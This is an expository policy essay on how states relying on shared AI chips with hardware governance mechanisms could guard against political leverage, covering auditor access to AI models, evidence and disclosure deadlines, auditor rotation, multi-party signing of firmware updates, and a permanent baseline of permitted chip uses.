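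Auditors increasingly use AI models to review code and find proofs, and one country's government was able to withdraw two of the best for 19 days. Nobody seems to have reported that this interrupted a hardware audit. But if a relying state had installed an emergency patch on the day of the withdrawal and had 30 days to approve it, its auditors would have had 11 days left when the models returned.

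The United States drew this leverage entirely from export control and didn't need to know anything about the hardware that foreign auditors were examining. It had similar power when it briefly restricted sales of chip design software to China in 2025.

Auditors can protect themselves against losing access to a better model by keeping an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer can't withdraw it. They should test it regularly on code with known flaws to learn how much worse their reviews would be without the better model. Machine-checked proofs are even less vulnerable to a loss of access, because a team can recheck them without the AI that found them.

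### Evidence, samples and deadlines

Several of these forms of pressure depend on relying states being unable to check the claims they hear. An agreement could require anyone who alleges a flaw in shared hardware to provide evidence within, say, 14 days, in public or to laboratories from at least two blocs. States could suspend purchases in the meantime, but the suspension would end if no evidence arrived. China could have ignored such a rule in 2025, and Chinese companies would still have followed their regulator, but third states would have known that nobody had supported the accusation with evidence.

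The rule would not suit every real flaw. Publishing a working attack before there is a fix would expose every user, and some evidence would reveal how an intelligence agency obtained it. Letting the accuser demonstrate the flaw on a device someone else has chosen would avoid most of the risk to users and some of the risk of revealing the agency's methods.

The right to have its own chips tested would protect a state better and cost less. The purchase contract could let the state open any chip it owns, send it to any laboratory and publish the results. The five or so chips needed to look for an off-switch in the masks would cost about $150,000. If one laboratory delayed its certificate for political reasons, the state could send samples to another. This works only if another competent laboratory isn't afraid of the first one's government, and if the supplier gives both laboratories the chip's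 layout.

Rotating auditors would make it riskier to hide a flaw, because a successor might find it. Suppose the first auditor conceals a flaw and each later one has an independent 40% chance of finding and reporting it. After three successors, or six years if terms last two years, there is still a 22% chance that nobody has reported it. Rotation also exposes the confidential design to more governments. Few laboratories could audit a leading-edge chip, and rotation would achieve little if all the auditors belonged to one alliance.

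Disclosure deadlines are common in software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An audit agreement could allow one day to warn all participating states that a serious flaw exists and 90 days to release the details.

A deadline starts only when somebody admits finding the flaw, so an intelligence agency can avoid it by keeping quiet. In the Windows case, the NSA could have concealed its discovery until the theft. Even disclosure may not lead to a fix, as Anthropic's record with open-source flaws suggests. The deadline would work best alongside payments to outside researchers, who might find the same flaw and have no reason to keep it secret.

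### Who has to sign an update

Governments have already used updates as leverage. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to Huawei, and Google stopped most of its business with the company. Commerce issued a temporary licence that allowed updates for existing phones and networks, and extended it several times before it expired in August 2020. People who had bought the phones years earlier depended on those extensions for some of their security fixes.

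A flexHEG can spread control over updates by requiring *k* of *n* approved parties to sign each one. Any *k* of them can force an update on everybody, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. Raising *k* makes a harmful update less likely but a security fix easier to block.

The table applies this to nine states. The last column assumes that each state has an independent 5% chance of failing to sign in time, perhaps because of an election, a court order or a shortage of engineers.

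| Signatures required | States needed to force a harmful update | States needed to block a fix | Chance that a fix gets enough signatures in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 99.2% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 63% |

If all nine states had to sign each update, the weakest could stop the strongest from adding a secret off-switch. But it could also leave everyone's chips vulnerable by failing to sign a security fix, even by accident. The chance that ten security fixes would all get through on time is about 1% if all nine signatures are required, and about 92% if seven are enough.

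A state might also block a fix deliberately, and one that could exploit the flaw would have the strongest reason to. An intelligence agency that was using the flaw could ask its government, or a dependent ally, to demand further review. The vetoing state would look cautious, and no outsider could prove otherwise without understanding the patch. A veto has ended international monitoring before. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although 13 of the 15 Security Council members voted for it, and the panel ceased work a month later.

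Requiring seven of nine states to approve an update looks like a reasonable compromise if the membership is balanced. Suppose five of the states have advanced chip industries and four do not. The five would need at least two of the four to pass an update, and any three of the four could block it. None of the four could veto an update alone, which also makes each one less worth bribing or threatening.

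Security fixes could follow a faster procedure. Five signatures would be enough to install an emergency patch, which would expire after 30 days unless seven states had signed by then. A state that refused would have to publish a technical reason, and silence would count as consent rather than as refusal, as it would for ordinary rule changes. The signatories could also require a machine-checked proof that an emergency patch leaves the training limit and the list of approved parties unchanged. The proof would not rule out every backdoor, but it would stop anyone from using an emergency to change the rules.

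A signature protects a state only if someone there understands what the state is signing. A team that can rebuild the firmware can at least confirm that the binary contains the published changes. Without such a team, the state would have to follow an ally's decision on whether to sign, which would in effect give the ally two signatures.

### Uses that no update can remove

A more ambitious safeguard would put a baseline of permitted uses into the guarantee processor's permanent code. The chips could then still do a certain amount of work, whatever later firmware required and even if a licence expired. A dispute over an update might slow a country's research without shutting down the computing its hospitals rely on.

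The baseline would have to be set by quantity rather than by use, because a processor that monitors the data moving through a chip can't reliably distinguish a hospital's work from an army's. The baseline might allow groups of up to 16 chips to work together. Sixteen chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of their peak speed, perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a month. They would need about 50 years to reach 10^25, the amount of training computation at which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk. They could still run many useful models that other people had trained.

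But a state with 2,000 chips would have 125 such groups. If it could combine their work over an ordinary network without losing speed, it could reach 10^25 operations in about five months. The baseline would therefore also need a limit on traffic between groups. Because developers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, a limit that seems safe when the chip is made may be too loose five years later.

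No update could close that loophole, because the designers would have built the baseline to survive updates. They also couldn't repair an ordinary mistake in the permanent code, just as Xilinx couldn't repair its flawed FPGAs. The permanent code should therefore be very short, preferably with a machine-checked proof, and auditors should examine it more closely than anything else on the device. Designers could also let the baseline lapse on a published date, such as ten years after manufacture. Buyers would then know from the start when the protection ended, and a bad limit would eventually expire.

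A baseline covers only hardware that has already arrived, so it can't protect a state from an exporter that refuses to sell it more AI chips. It also can't protect the state from a timer hidden in a chip. In a long dispute, the baseline would lose value as chips failed and newer models outgrew them, though a few years might be enough to find another supplier.
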